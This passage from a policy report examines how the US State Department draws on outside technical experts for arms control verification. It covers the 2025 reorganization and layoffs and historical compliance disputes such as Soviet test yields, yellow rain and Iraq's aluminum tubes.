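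In its 2014 list, the State Department asked for a demonstration of an information barrier that inspectors could fully authenticate. Nine years later, the committee's public summary still described practical methods for confirming warheads, especially with trusted information barriers, as "not yet mature". Joint American and British research had made it much easier to detect plutonium passing through a doorway, but the two countries still had no complete system that could also detect highly enriched uranium and high explosives.

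The physics of inspecting warheads may simply be harder than that of detecting nuclear tests, but the two problems also differ in who needs them solved. The Air Force has to detect foreign tests whether or not diplomats are negotiating, so it has its own reasons to push for better sensors. Tools for inspecting warheads are useful mainly if there is a treaty, and the NNSA kept only a "modest portfolio" of arms control work, which the committee recommended sustaining regardless of the international climate. Borrowing experts seems to work best when their home agency also needs the work for its own purposes.

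### The department's list of needs

In November 2020, the State Department's verification bureau told the committee that its yearly list had been "largely ineffective" in steering other agencies' research. According to the National Academies, the bureau blamed a lack of sustained advocacy and the separate priorities of each agency and research program. It also said senior officials did not meet regularly to coordinate research.

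The leaders of the NNSA's research office and the Defense Threat Reduction Agency had given the committee a different account a month earlier, saying that the agencies understood one another's needs and priorities very well.

Both accounts can be true, because a program manager can understand what the State Department wants and still spend the money on something else. The leaders of the research agencies were describing communication, while the department was complaining about results. The department's complaint is more credible, because it amounted to admitting that one of its own projects had failed. Still, the department had an interest in blaming other agencies' priorities, and the interim report does not track which items on the list got funding.

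The 2014 list suggests another reason for its weak influence. The section on nuclear tests is specific about what scientists don't understand and why it matters. Other entries are just headings, such as "Radiation Technology" and "Chain of Custody". In the section on space, the State Department wondered whether anyone could "divine" the intentions behind close encounters between American satellites and debris. A footnote on internet-connected devices tells a story about an alarm clock that instructs a coffee maker to start later. A manager with a limited budget could not tell from entries like these which need was most urgent or how well a new instrument had to perform. (The list is unclassified, which limits how much detail it can give, and the department offered a fuller description of the test detection research on request.)

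The best section also relied on other agencies, since it refers readers to research topics that the Air Force and the NNSA had suggested. Those agencies felt that they understood the department's needs, which is unsurprising because some of the ideas were theirs. Even asking a laboratory for help takes some technical expertise, and the department got part of that expertise from other agencies.

The Air Force Technical Applications Center, by contrast, publishes a detailed 20-year research roadmap and once a year brings together the people who fund, conduct and use the research. Because it operates sensors itself, it can specify exactly what a new one has to do. Even with this planning, it has had difficulty turning other agencies' research into working equipment.

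### What a borrower needs

Borrowing experts works reliably only if the department has some influence over the laboratory or agency that lends them, because it pays for the work or has the authority to order it, or if it employs someone competent to tell a good answer from a bad one.

#### Money

Congress gave the department a little money for this purpose in 1999, when it created the Key Verification Assets Fund, usually called the V Fund. Christopher Ford, then the senior White House official on weapons of mass destruction, praised the fund as a source of "catalytic" investments that could bring in partners from outside government (Ford 2017). Its projects from 2021 to 2023 cost an average of $213,000 each, according to the State Department's *Broad Agency Announcement (BAA) for the Key Verification Assets Fund* (2024). One year of the NNSA's nonproliferation research budget would pay for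 about 3,600 such projects.

A fund this small can't change a laboratory's priorities, but $213,000 would pay a university team to rework a laboratory's estimate as a second opinion. It would also pay for an early study of whether an agreement could be verified at all. In one undated call, the State Department asked for such a study on AI and autonomous systems. Universities, companies, foreign organizations and the laboratories could all bid for the money.

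The 2024 call was less focused. It invited proposals for practical tools to carry out a political declaration on the military use of AI, and for ways to reduce the risk that using AI in strategic decisions could worsen a crisis. But it also invited work on region-wide missile defenses, which a typical V Fund project could hardly begin to develop.

It is unclear what became of the fund. The bureau that ran it disappeared in the July 2025 merger. Congress created the fund by law, so the reorganization alone should not have abolished it, but it may not be supporting any projects.

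The merged bureau still pays outsiders for technical work. In 2026 it offered $4 million for two to five projects on AI models that work with molecules and could help someone make a weapon, according to the State Department's *Mitigating Proliferation Risks Posed by Artificial Intelligence Enabled Molecular Models*. That averages at least $800,000 a project, several times what the V Fund used to spend. The money comes from a separate account, the Nonproliferation and Disarmament Fund.

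#### Authority

The law makes the State Department responsible for judging compliance but doesn't give it control over other agencies' research. Its best substitute has been a leading role in the committees where agencies coordinate. In 2004 its verification bureau chaired the interagency group on treaty monitoring and co-chaired another on arms control technology. When the government wrote its 2019 plan for nuclear defense research, the Energy Department, the Pentagon and the White House science office led the work, and the State Department was one of nine other members.

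The lack of authority has affected the department's own diplomacy. The department helped launch the International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification, in which countries with and without nuclear weapons work out how to verify that a warhead has been eliminated. American laboratories supplied experts, but the committee found that the NNSA had not always fully supported their participation.

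The department can't dictate what intelligence it receives either. Yleem Poblete, who ran the verification bureau during the first Trump administration, complained in testimony printed in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Arms Control, International Security, and U.S. Assistance to Europe* (2025) that intelligence agencies had used the findings of international organizations "instead of providing U.S. intelligence". This is one former official's account, and she also accused colleagues of manipulating the department's clearance process. If she is right, though, the department sometimes relied on intelligence agencies for judgments that those agencies had taken from international organizations.

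#### A competent reader

A department with little money or authority can still do well if it understands the technical answers it gets. Suppose a laboratory reports that a suspicious tremor came from a very small nuclear explosion. A competent reader will ask whether the estimate of its size assumes hard rock, how many known explosions from that region the analysts had for comparison, and how much larger the bomb could have been if it was set off in an underground cavity. An official who doesn't know to ask these questions may present the estimate to a foreign government as if it were certain.

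Having someone who can evaluate technical advice matters most when the sources of that advice disagree or have a stake in the answer. These cases worried the 1999 committee. In 2002, for example, American agencies disagreed over whether Iraq wanted aluminum tubes for enriching uranium or for making rockets.

Los Alamos and Livermore design American warheads, so they have a stake in any treaty that would stop the United States from testing them. Their scientists also advise on whether the United States could detect cheating under such a treaty. That advice may be honest, but the department should be able to check it. A laboratory scientist on loan would evaluate it better than almost anyone, but would also expect to return to the laboratory.

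The best example of successful borrowing, nuclear verification, comes from the arms control side of the department, which already had many technical staff able to interpret the experts' answers. This weakens the claim that borrowing can replace in-house experts. The example shows that the department doesn't need its own seismic network or weapons laboratory, but it provides little evidence of how well borrowing would work in an office with no technical staff.

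### Outside scholars

The department can also turn to universities, whose scientists don't work for the agencies that build weapons or collect intelligence but aren't always independent of them. In 2021 the NNSA was funding three university groups in nuclear security and verification at $5 million a year each, partly to train future laboratory staff. Professors in such groups who dispute a laboratory's estimate may be disagreeing with the agency that pays their students.

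Until 2025, the Office of Analytic Outreach, part of the department's intelligence bureau, connected government analysts with experts from universities, think tanks and research institutions. The department closed the office as part of the reorganization, and its last event was on May 22, 2025, according to an internal email that The Guardian obtained and The Foreign Service Journal (2025) reported.

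Arms control may have lost little, since it is unclear how many of the office's events dealt with science or weapons. Analysts can still call professors themselves. But analysts who are new to a subject often don't know whom to call or which professors other specialists take seriously, and the office could help with that. Analysts who cover AI may miss the office most, because so many leading researchers work for the companies whose claims the department needs to check.

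## The case for a smaller, reorganized department, and the staff it lost

The officials who reorganized the State Department in 2025 thought its main problem was duplication among its offices rather than a shortage of experts. In their view, too many offices did similar work, and people who should have been cooperating spent their time arguing over who was in charge. If they were right, hiring or borrowing more physicists would not have ended those arguments.

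### The official case

Under Secretary Thomas DiNanno gave the fullest public defense of the reorganization to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in March 2026. DiNanno said the old department was "sclerotic and slow moving". One bureau worked on limiting the weapons countries already had and another on stopping their spread, and the two were "often at odds with each other". Since July 2025 both jobs have belonged to the Bureau of Arms Control and Nonproliferation, under Assistant Secretary Christopher Yeaw.

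DiNanno also complained that the department had neither foreseen how hostile governments would use new technology nor responded when they did. He said the department created the Bureau of Emerging Threats "to close this gap".

Suppose a Chinese company offers to build a satellite ground station in South America. A space specialist would ask what the antennas could track, and a cyber specialist would ask who controlled the data. If they work in different bureaus, the US ambassador may get two conflicting memos, or none because each bureau thought the other would write one. DiNanno argues that a single bureau with orders to look for such cases will notice them sooner and give one answer.

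Officials defended the job cuts on similar grounds. When the layoffs began in July 2025, a spokesperson told FedScoop that many of the eliminated offices were outdated or duplicated one another, and that the department was keeping its essential staff and moving them elsewhere. Software is also supposed to take on some of the work. According to the State Department's *Congressional Budget Justification* (2026), an AI assistant called StateChat saved employees an estimated 1.5 million hours in 2025. That is about 28 hours for each of its 53,000 users. The savings are useful, but they came mostly from tasks such as drafting and summarizing, which are only a small part of a weapons chemist's job.

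People outside the department's leadership also saw overlap. Merry Walker, a Foreign Service officer who had worked for the department's special envoy on critical technology, told FedScoop that she saw the logic of reorganizing because some of the science and technology work was redundant. In 2025, officials in the digital bureau told the GAO, Congress's auditor, that they still had trouble defining who did what on issues several offices shared.

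DiNanno offered the Senate some early results. In 2025 the department more than doubled the number of visas it refused in order to protect sensitive technology, mostly to Chinese nationals. It also sent other governments more than 100 formal requests to stop shipments that could have helped illicit missile programs. But the visa figure covers all of 2025, and the bureaus merged only in July. More refusals also don't show better judgment unless someone checks whether the applicants' research involved sensitive technology.

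DiNanno's claim that the department had failed to anticipate new threats is overstated. The first Trump administration had proposed a similar bureau in 2019. By 2025 the department had a digital bureau, an envoy's office for AI and quantum computing, and an arms control office that handled the security side of AI. Those offices may have done their jobs badly, but DiNanno gave no example of a threat they had missed. He also had little record to point to for Emerging Threats. ABC Audio's *State Department launches effort to counter cyberattacks, AI risks from Iran, others* (2026) reported that the department formally notified Congress of the bureau's creation only that month.

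### What inspectors found in 2004

The best evidence for DiNanno's view dates from 2004, when the department's inspectors examined the three bureaus that had taken over the work of ACDA, the old arms control agency: Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Verification and Compliance. They admired the staff but thought the bureaus' structure was wrong.

*The Bureau of Arms Control* (2004), a report by the State Department's Office of Inspector General, found that employees mostly agreed and complained mainly about structure rather than resources. The three bureaus had about 352 employees, which staff generally thought was enough. But the nonproliferation staff were overworked, while some arms control staff were embarrassed by how little they had to do. The three front offices alone employed 35 people. After five years, none of the bureaus had an approved written description of its duties.

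At a 2004 meeting on the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty, the under secretary, three assistant secretaries and an ambassador all spoke for the United States, and other delegations had to guess whose statements counted. Bureaus also sent the department's leaders competing memos, and even a technically correct memo is of limited use if another contradicts it and nobody has the authority to choose between them.

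The rivalry also wasted expertise. The verification bureau thought the department's intelligence bureau gave it too little help, so it started building its own intelligence staff. Several employees told the inspectors they had no training as intelligence analysts and felt uncomfortable doing the work, according to the State Department Office of Inspector General's *Bureau of Verification and Compliance* (2004).

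The verification bureau had advantages that supporters of in-house expertise want, but its annual compliance report to Congress was still badly late. Congress had given the bureau special authority to hire scientists, and it had about a dozen people on loan, including some from the nuclear laboratories at Los Alamos and Sandia. The latest report covered both 2000 and 2001 and had arrived in June 2003. The assistant secretary said the delay would produce a better report, but many of the people the inspectors interviewed thought she had taken on too many projects at once.

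The inspectors recommended merging the arms control and nonproliferation bureaus and turning verification into a smaller unit that reported directly to the Secretary. They expected these changes to require no extra staff or money.

Their findings support what DiNanno says about rivalry between bureaus, but give less support to the case for a smaller staff. The arms control experts were idle mainly because the Bush administration was negotiating so little. The START treaty of 1991, which cut American and Soviet nuclear forces, ran to hundreds of pages, and people who had negotiated it still worked in the bureau. The only new nuclear treaty since ACDA's merger was three pages long, and a few senior officials had negotiated it. The bureau's strategic negotiations office had gradually lost half its staff.

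In 2009, the United States was negotiating New START, a detailed treaty with inspections, and needed people who knew how to write one. Judging by the workload five years earlier, the remaining negotiators would have seemed surplus. In *US arms control office critically understaffed under Trump, experts say* (2019), Borger quoted a warning about such experts from Frank Rose, an assistant secretary for arms control until 2017: "You don't grow these people overnight." The department can hire generalists when work picks up, but it can't quickly hire people who remember why the Russians objected to a particular inspection rule.

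### What happened after the 2005 merger

The Bush administration merged the two bureaus in 2005. It kept a separate verification bureau, though, and gave it responsibility for START.

Three years later, a group of former officials told the Senate that the department had made things worse. Wulf, Rust and Ward (2008), in *Securing the Nonproliferation Capability of the Department of State*, listed the merged bureau's duties, which included six treaties, five export control regimes, three international organizations and missile defense. They thought this was too much for staff who were supposed to focus on stopping the spread of nuclear weapons, and they wanted a separate arms control bureau again. They were closer to the inspectors on verification, and thought an office of 10 to 15 people could do everything the law required of the verification bureau.

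Wulf and colleagues also described a "significant loss" of civil servants in recent years. They did not count the departures, but they explained why experts might leave without being laid off. The department had cut the number of senior civil service posts in these bureaus and given several office director jobs to Foreign Service officers, who had few incentives to learn the subject. Physical scientists could find good jobs elsewhere, and they had a reason to take them if the next director would probably be a diplomat on a short assignment.

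Most of the group had worked for ACDA or in the department's nonproliferation offices, and some plainly missed the old agency. But their explanation is plausible, and it means officials can't judge a merger only by how many posts it eliminates. Some of its effect on expertise comes later, as specialists work out what the new structure means for their careers.

Merging the bureaus didn't end the rivalry either. The inspectors complained of it in 2004, the former officials in 2008, and DiNanno in 2026, after several reorganizations. The next dispute may already have started. Inside Cybersecurity's *Ex-cyber diplomat* (2026) reported that a former cyber diplomat warned in March 2026 that Emerging Threats could conflict with the department's existing structure. Chris Painter, the top US cyber diplomat from 2011 to 2017, made a similar prediction in July 2025, telling Cybersecurity Dive that he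 expected "turf wars" once the officials who handled cyberattacks and those who handled digital policy had different bosses.

Some of these boundaries are better than others, and one bureau for arms control and nonproliferation may well work better than two. But a merger usually creates a new boundary somewhere else, so the department shouldn't expect reorganizing to make up for losing many specialists.

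### The specialists who left

Political purges of arms control experts predate all of these bureaus. Michael Krepon, a former ACDA official who co-founded the Stimson Center, a Washington research group, described them in Arms Control Wonk's *Restoring U.S. Arms Control Expertise* (2020). After the first strategic arms agreements with the Soviet Union in 1972, 17 of ACDA's top 20 officials left in a purge under President Nixon. The Reagan administration removed others, including Krepon, and more left when John Bolton took charge of arms control at the State Department in 2001. Krepon therefore doubted that Congress could protect expertise by creating a new agency, because a hostile administration would fill it with people who opposed its work.

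A well-known example from the first Trump administration is the Office of Strategic Stability and Deterrence Affairs, which was responsible for carrying out nuclear treaties with Russia. Former staff told Borger that it had shrunk from 14 people to four in about two years, with most of the departures at the end of 2018. The State Department declined to comment, according to The American Conservative, which quoted part of Borger's article.

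A Russian official later said that a round of strategic talks planned for November 2019 had been "postponed indefinitely" because of staff changes at the State Department, according to the Arms Control Association's *Moscow Expresses Frustration About U.S. Stance on New START*. Moscow had an interest in blaming Washington, and the official may have meant changes among senior appointees rather than the loss of treaty specialists.

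Pranay Vaddi, who had worked in the shrunken office, thought the lack of staff was a smaller handicap than the lack of political appointees with White House backing to pursue arms control. This partly supports the view that a clear mission matters more than headcount. But the department lacked a clear mission in 2019 because Bolton, by then the national security adviser, opposed the treaties the office existed to carry out, and merging bureaus would not have changed his mind.

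The 2025 layoffs covered more subjects. Nextgov/FCW's *State Department cuts hit cyber diplomats doing international engagements* reported that the digital bureau had expected AI specialists and quantum scientists with doctorates to transfer from other offices, but the department largely eliminated those offices first. According to FedScoop, some employees of the science cooperation office who knew they were about to lose their jobs handed their work to colleagues elsewhere, and the department then laid off some of those colleagues too. Walker, who had accepted the case for reorganizing, was surprised that the department dismissed its AI teams while the White House was calling AI a priority.

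In The Foreign Service Journal (2025), a laid-off civil servant described the layoffs on the weapons side of the department. The writer had a doctorate in physical science, advised the department on chemical and biological weapons, and managed nonproliferation programs worth more than $50 million. The layoffs removed almost every working-level federal employee in the writer's office, which formally remained because a law had established it. Comparable offices in the same bureau lost nobody, not even probationary employees.

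If this account is accurate, the department chose which offices to cut without comparing what individuals knew. That is a reasonable way to remove duplicate functions but a poor way to keep rare skills, because whether a scientist kept her job depended on which office she worked in that July.

A retired official with 30 years in nuclear nonproliferation went further in another issue of The Foreign Service Journal, claiming that "no one" remained who could handle disarmament issues at the United Nations and in Geneva. This is probably an exaggeration. The cuts did not directly affect the writer's own office, which worked on multilateral nonproliferation.

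In September 2025 the office of Rep. John Garamendi, a California Democrat, published a letter in which eight members of Congress asked Rubio which nuclear and chemical weapons experts had left, what training they had, how long they had served and whether the department would rehire any of them. Full answers would settle much of the argument over the layoffs, but none appear to be public.

The table gathers the main figures since 1999.

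| Date | Loss | Source | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999–2004 | Strategic negotiations office shrank by half | State Department Office of Inspector General | High, though the office also had less work |
| 2004 | 15 of 102 posts vacant in Arms Control; 20 of 82 in Verification and Compliance | State Department Office of Inspector General | High, but a vacancy doesn't always mean that someone left |
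| Up to 2008 | "Significant loss" of civil servants | Wulf and colleagues | Weak on size: former officials, no count |
| 2017–2019 | Strategic stability office fell from 14 staff to four | Borger | Fair: former staff, no official confirmation |
| July 2025 | 1,107 civil servants and 246 Foreign Service officers across the department | FedScoop | High: from the department's own notice, but no breakdown by skill |
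| July 2025 | About 17 people in the science cooperation office | FedScoop | Fair: estimate by two laid-off officials that includes contractors |
| July 2025 | Nine to 11 people in the digital bureau; all five civil servants in the technology envoy's office | Cybersecurity Dive | Fair: three anonymous sources |
| July 2025 | AI specialists and quantum scientists | Nextgov/FCW | Weak on size: an anonymous former official, no count |
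| July 2025 | Senior experts and posts in nuclear testing, verification and chemical weapons | Office of Rep. John Garamendi | Weak on size: lawmakers citing other reports, no count |
| July 2025 | Nearly all working-level federal posts in one weapons office | The Foreign Service Journal | Fair: first-hand but anonymous, no count |

The figures can't be combined into a total. Some of the July 2025 rows overlap, and the most reliable number covers the whole department, including people who had nothing to do with technology. The rows that matter most for arms control, on nuclear testing and chemical weapons, have no numbers. The layoff figures also exclude people who resigned. The department offered two rounds of paid resignation in 2025, and a specialist with good prospects outside government might well have accepted.

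Most of these figures count people or posts, which is a crude measure of expertise. Krepon cited union data showing that the department lost 176 of its most senior diplomats between December 2016 and December 2018, but presumably few of them were scientists. For offices and bureaus this small, it would help more to know who left than how many. The office that fell from 14 people to four may or may not have kept its best treaty lawyer, and a bureau that loses a tenth of its staff can lose all its knowledge of a subject if only one person understood it.

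### Staffing in late 2026

The number of technical staff in either Emerging Threats or the merged arms control bureau is not public. DiNanno gave the Senate no staff numbers for them. The nearest baseline is from 2015, when the department's defense-related bureaus had more than 100 people with technical degrees. Nobody has published a comparable figure since, so the share of those experts who remain is unknown.

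Emerging Threats did not have to start from nothing. Cybersecurity Dive reported that it would take over the digital bureau's cyberspace security division, which coordinated responses to cyberattacks and promoted international rules for behavior online. That should have given it some experienced people. But the department sent a termination notice to the official in charge of that work, Liesyl Franz, who had more than 20 years of experience in cyber policy. (She had appeal rights, and former colleagues disagreed about whether she had lost her job or gone on leave.)

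The bureau's early hiring seemed unlikely to bring in many technical specialists. One vacancy in its front office was open only to State Department employees, so an AI researcher at a university or company could not apply. The assessments covered writing, teamwork, customer service and "technology orientation", among other things. Those criteria may be sensible for a front office, which mostly manages paperwork and staff, and other vacancies may have required more technical expertise.

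The department's budget request for fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026, is the best public guide to its plans. The department asked Congress for $9.2 million for 32 new civil service positions, including posts in Emerging Threats, DiNanno's office and the bureau that handles arms sales. It did not say how many positions each office would get or how many would require technical training. In July 2025, the department laid off about 35 times that many civil servants.

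These posts are also only a request, and they come in a lean budget. The administration asked for 29.1 percent less for diplomacy, foreign aid and related programs than Congress had approved the year before, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Security, Department of State, and Related Programs*. The department as a whole expected to have 17,236 employees, fewer than at the end of fiscal year 2025. (The previous year's request was even less informative. AFSA (2025), the diplomats' union, pointed out that it left out the effects of the reorganization, although the department was already planning up to 1,873 domestic layoffs.)

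While it was shrinking in 2025, the department hired 400 people to run foreign aid programs it had inherited from the US Agency for International Development. It evidently could make exceptions to the hiring freeze for work it considered urgent, but there is no public sign of a similar effort to hire weapons scientists or AI specialists.

There is no public count of laid-off technical specialists who have returned. Newhouse (2026) reported in *A year after State layoffs, ex-feds say US is paying the price* that a bill before Congress in July 2026 would let dismissed Foreign Service officers return without retaking the entrance test. The bill would do little to restore technical expertise, because the specialists are mostly civil servants, who don't take that test and made up more than four-fifths of those laid off.

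A bureau of ten well-chosen people with access to the Secretary may achieve more than the 352 who were fighting one another in 2004. But the department would have to choose people for what they know and give them time to learn one another's subjects. Its 2025 layoffs seem to have gone office by office, and its new bureau, Emerging Threats, has a very broad mandate, from undersea cables to outer space. If the bureau has only a handful of technical staff, it will depend on other agencies and companies for most of its facts.

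The arms control bureau faces much the same problem as its predecessor did in 2004, when inspectors found verification experts in an office with too little work. New START expired in February 2026, so specialists in nuclear verification have less to do, and a manager looking for savings might reasonably wonder why the department employs them. But DiNanno told the Senate that any new agreement had to be "verifiable and enforceable", and the administration wants one that includes China. If China or Russia ever agrees to talks, someone in the department will have to judge whether a proposed inspection would detect a hidden warhead. It is not clear that the department still has people who can do that.

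## Whether expertise has led to better judgements on treaty violations

Losing specialists does the most damage if they improve the department's judgments, and past disputes over treaty violations give some idea of whether they do. In three of the four disputes below, later evidence largely settled the technical question. The fourth began in February 2026 and is still open.

### Soviet test yields in the 1980s

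The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited American and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, the explosive force of 150,000 tons of TNT. In January 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that a number of Soviet tests were a "likely violation". It admitted the evidence was ambiguous but repeated the charge in later reports.

The United States had no instruments beside the Soviet bombs. It had seismographs thousands of kilometers away, and analysts worked back from the size of the tremor to the size of the explosion with a simple formula:

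m = a + b log Y

Here m is the seismic magnitude, measured from the first and fastest waves to arrive, Y is the yield in kilotons, and the logarithm is to base 10. The constant a is the magnitude that a one-kiloton explosion would produce at the test site, and b is how much the magnitude rises when the yield grows tenfold. Seismologists can't calculate a and b accurately enough from theory alone, so they derive them from the magnitudes of explosions with known yields.

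The constants that relate seismic magnitude to yield were easy to work out for Nevada, since the government had declassified the yields of enough American tests. The Soviet Union had published almost nothing useful about its main test site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. The Nevada constants don't work there because the upper mantle beneath Nevada is hot and absorbs much of a seismic wave's energy, while the older, colder rock beneath Semipalatinsk lets more of it through. The same bomb therefore produces a stronger seismic signal at a distance if it goes off in Kazakhstan.

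Suppose distant stations record a Soviet test at magnitude 6.05. The calculation below applies constants that seismologists commonly use for the two sites.

| Constants | a | b | log Y = (6.05 − a) / b | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nevada | 3.92 | 0.81 | 2.63 | About 430 kilotons |
| Semipalatinsk | 4.45 | 0.75 | 2.13 | About 136 kilotons |

The constants for Nevada put the test's yield at almost three times the legal limit, while those for Semipalatinsk put it within the limit. The gap comes entirely from geology. A bomb of exactly 150 kilotons would register a seismic magnitude of about 5.68 in Nevada and 6.08 at Semipalatinsk.

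Government analysts knew about this bias and corrected for it, so the argument was mostly about whether they corrected enough. If an analyst subtracted 0.2 from the magnitude, half the correction needed, and then used the Nevada constants, the estimated yield would still be about 240 kilotons. An analyst could therefore allow for geology in good faith and still find a violation.

Several seismologists thought the correction was too small. Lynn Sykes of Columbia University used a different type of seismic wave to argue in 1984 that the Soviets were complying. Evernden, a geophysicist at the US Geological Survey, and Marsh, a defense analyst at Argonne National Laboratory, set out the geological explanation in *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests* (Physics Today, 1987). They cite an unclassified report on regional bias that Evernden submitted to ACDA, the government's arms control agency,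 in 1977, seven years before the administration made its charge.

Congress then asked its own technical staff at the Office of Technology Assessment. The office's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988) concluded that the Soviet tests were consistent with observing the 150-kiloton limit. Some individual estimates were above 150 kilotons, but imperfect measurements would be expected to scatter that much even if the true yields were at or below the limit.

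The two governments tested the method at Semipalatinsk on September 14, 1988. American scientists put a cable in a hole near a Soviet bomb, and the shock wave crushed the cable as it spread. The speed of the shock wave gave the yield without any assumptions about the mantle. Sykes and Ekstrom (1989), in *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations*, estimated the same explosion from distant seismic records and got 113 kilotons, close to the measurements on site. They used calibration curves drawn up before the experiment, so they could not have adjusted the constants to fit the answer. Otherwise, officials who disliked the idea of a complete test ban could have dismissed Sykes and Evernden as campaigners, since both had argued publicly that such a ban could be verified.

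Soviet scientists later published the yields of some past tests, which allowed further checks. Ringdal (1989), at the Norwegian seismic institute NORSAR, compared four of these yields with Western data. Measurements of a slower wave that travels mainly through the crust tracked the published yields closely, while the usual magnitudes scattered far more. Ringdal and Marshall (1989) had already analyzed 96 explosions at the site's Shagan River area and found a magnitude bias of about 0.15 between its southwestern and northeastern parts. With the Semipalatinsk constants, a difference of 0.15 changes the estimated yield by nearly 60 percent. An official would not have learned of these differences by asking only whether the analysts had "corrected for geology."

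On September 25, 1990, the Senate unanimously approved the treaty, with new arrangements for verification, ending what van der Vink and Paine describe as a nearly decade-long debate. The outside seismologists had been right about the central question. (They could not prove that every Soviet test stayed under 150 kilotons, but the two countries had agreed in the 1970s to tolerate an occasional slight breach by accident.)

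### "Yellow rain"

In September 1981 Secretary of State Alexander Haig announced in West Berlin that the United States had physical evidence of toxin weapons in Southeast Asia. Refugees from Laos and Cambodia had said that aircraft released a yellow substance and that people then bled, vomited and died. Haig blamed trichothecenes, poisons that certain molds produce, and American officials said the Soviet Union had supplied them to its allies. Using such weapons would have broken two treaties. In 1982 the State Department attributed more than 10,000 deaths to chemical and toxin attacks in Laos, Cambodia and Afghanistan.

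The physical evidence in Haig's speech came from one sample of leaf and stem from Cambodia. Chester Mirocha, a plant pathologist at the University of Minnesota, had found high levels of the toxins in it and later reported them in several other samples. The department had borrowed expertise as intended, by going to a university specialist who knew the molds that produce these toxins well.

Other laboratories could not repeat his results. The US Army's chemical laboratory tested dozens of samples and did not find the toxins, and neither did Britain's defense laboratory at Porton Down. Laboratories can get different results because one uses a more sensitive method, because toxins decay in storage, or because one has contaminated its samples. To resolve the disagreement, several laboratories would need to test portions of the same material, along with leaves from villages where nobody had reported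 an attack. American officials had too little of either kind of evidence when they made the accusation.

British scientists also noticed that the yellow spots were full of pollen. American officials suggested that the Soviets had added it so that the poison would lodge in people's lungs. Nobody had predicted pollen before the scientists found it, and the explanation let officials treat an awkward discovery as further proof.

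Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, and several colleagues proposed in 1983 that the yellow material was honeybee feces. The pollen grains in it had lost their protein, as they do when bees digest them, and came from plants that grow in the region. Southeast Asian honeybees leave their nests in swarms and defecate in flight, producing a shower of yellow drops. Meselson and the bee specialist Thomas Seeley went to Thailand in 1984 and were caught in one of these showers.

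The testimony also came into doubt when a joint State and Defense Department team, working in Thailand from 1983 to 1985, re-examined reports of attacks. The team found that some witnesses had not seen what earlier interviewers had recorded them as seeing, and it could not confirm the attacks. Julian Robinson, Jeanne Guillemin and Meselson obtained many of the team's documents and published its findings in *Foreign Policy* in 1987.

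The United States has never withdrawn the accusation. Defenders of the accusation reasonably point out that the bees explain the yellow spots but not the deaths. The Hmong in Laos were under military attack and many of them died, and some researchers still think a chemical agent of some kind was involved. But Haig made a narrower claim, that there was physical proof that a particular class of toxin had been used. That claim is poorly supported, because most laboratories that looked for the toxins did not find them.

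The team in Thailand is the most interesting part of the story for judging the case for in-house experts. Its government specialists, some of them from the State Department, did careful work and reached an uncomfortable result, but only after the Secretary had spoken. The public learned of the result from three academics.

### Iraq's aluminum tubes

In 2001 Iraq tried to buy 60,000 tubes of high-strength aluminum, and a shipment was intercepted in Jordan. The alloy can be used to make rotors, the spinning tubes in centrifuges that enrich uranium, or the bodies of small artillery rockets. Iraq was barred from seeking the tubes for either use, but only their use in centrifuges would have meant that it was rebuilding a nuclear weapons program.

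The CIA argued that the tubes were meant for centrifuges, citing the strength of the alloy, the tight manufacturing tolerances, the high price and the secrecy of the purchase. Centrifuge specialists at the Energy Department, many of them connected with the Oak Ridge laboratory, thought the tubes were poorly suited to that use. The tubes were too narrow for an efficient rotor, and their walls were about three times as thick as those of the early design the CIA had in mind. They also had a coating that an engineer would have to remove before using them in a centrifuge. Their diameter, length and alloy matched those of an 81-millimeter rocket that Iraq already made.

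The US intelligence agencies had to combine these views in a formal estimate in October 2002. Most sided with the CIA. So did the Army's intelligence center for ground weapons, the one group whose job was to know about rockets. Its analysts wrongly said that the tubes were unsuitable for rockets.

The State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research dissented from the 2002 National Intelligence Estimate's judgment that Iraq was seeking aluminum tubes for uranium centrifuges. The bureau had weapons analysts but no centrifuge laboratory, and it wrote that it "accepts the judgment of technical experts" at the Energy Department, who had concluded that the tubes were poorly suited to centrifuges. The bureau thought they were most likely meant for artillery rockets.

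The bureau assessed the Energy Department's advice for itself. Energy agreed with the CIA that Iraq was probably restarting its nuclear program, but based that conclusion on other evidence. The State Department's analysts accepted Energy's engineering analysis but rejected its wider conclusion, because they didn't think the other evidence was strong enough either. They could tell which advice came from people who had built centrifuges and which was a general judgment that State was equally able to make.

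Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the American case against Iraq to the UN Security Council on February 5, 2003. His department's intelligence bureau had reviewed drafts of the speech and listed 38 claims in one draft as weak or unsubstantiated. Powell's team removed or changed 28 of those claims, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's 2004 report on prewar intelligence.

Powell still included the aluminum tubes in his speech to the UN Security Council. He acknowledged that experts disagreed about them, but said that most American experts thought they were meant for centrifuges. He added that their tolerances were far tighter than the United States required for comparable rockets. Two days earlier, the State Department's intelligence bureau had warned him about that comparison in a memo. An American 70-millimeter rocket, the Mark 66, used the same grade of aluminum and had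 similar tolerances, a point that listeners could follow without a physics degree.

International inspectors had told the Council a week before the speech that the tubes seemed to be for rockets, and they said so more firmly in March. After the invasion, the American-led Iraq Survey Group searched for a centrifuge program, found none, and concluded that rockets were the best explanation for the tubes.

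Like the other agencies, the intelligence bureau wrongly believed that Iraq probably had chemical and biological weapons. On the tubes, it could rely on specialists elsewhere in the government who had worked with the equipment, and it had the sense to prefer their judgment to that of a larger number of agencies that hadn't. It lacked that advantage on chemical and biological weapons.

### The alleged Chinese test of June 2020

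The department's latest accusation concerns an event far smaller than any of the disputed Soviet tests. Under Secretary Thomas DiNanno told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva on February 6, 2026, that China had conducted nuclear explosive tests, including one on June 22, 2020, and prepared for others with yields in the hundreds of tons. According to the official text of the speech, in DiNanno's *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation* (2026), China had hidden its activities by "decoupling", or exploding bombs in large underground cavities.

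*U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) reports that the United States has for the first time directly accused China of breaking its obligations under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. In 2019, the State Department had said only that China had "probably" carried out several weapons-related tests or experiments in 2018. Neither the United States nor China has ratified the treaty, which is not in force.

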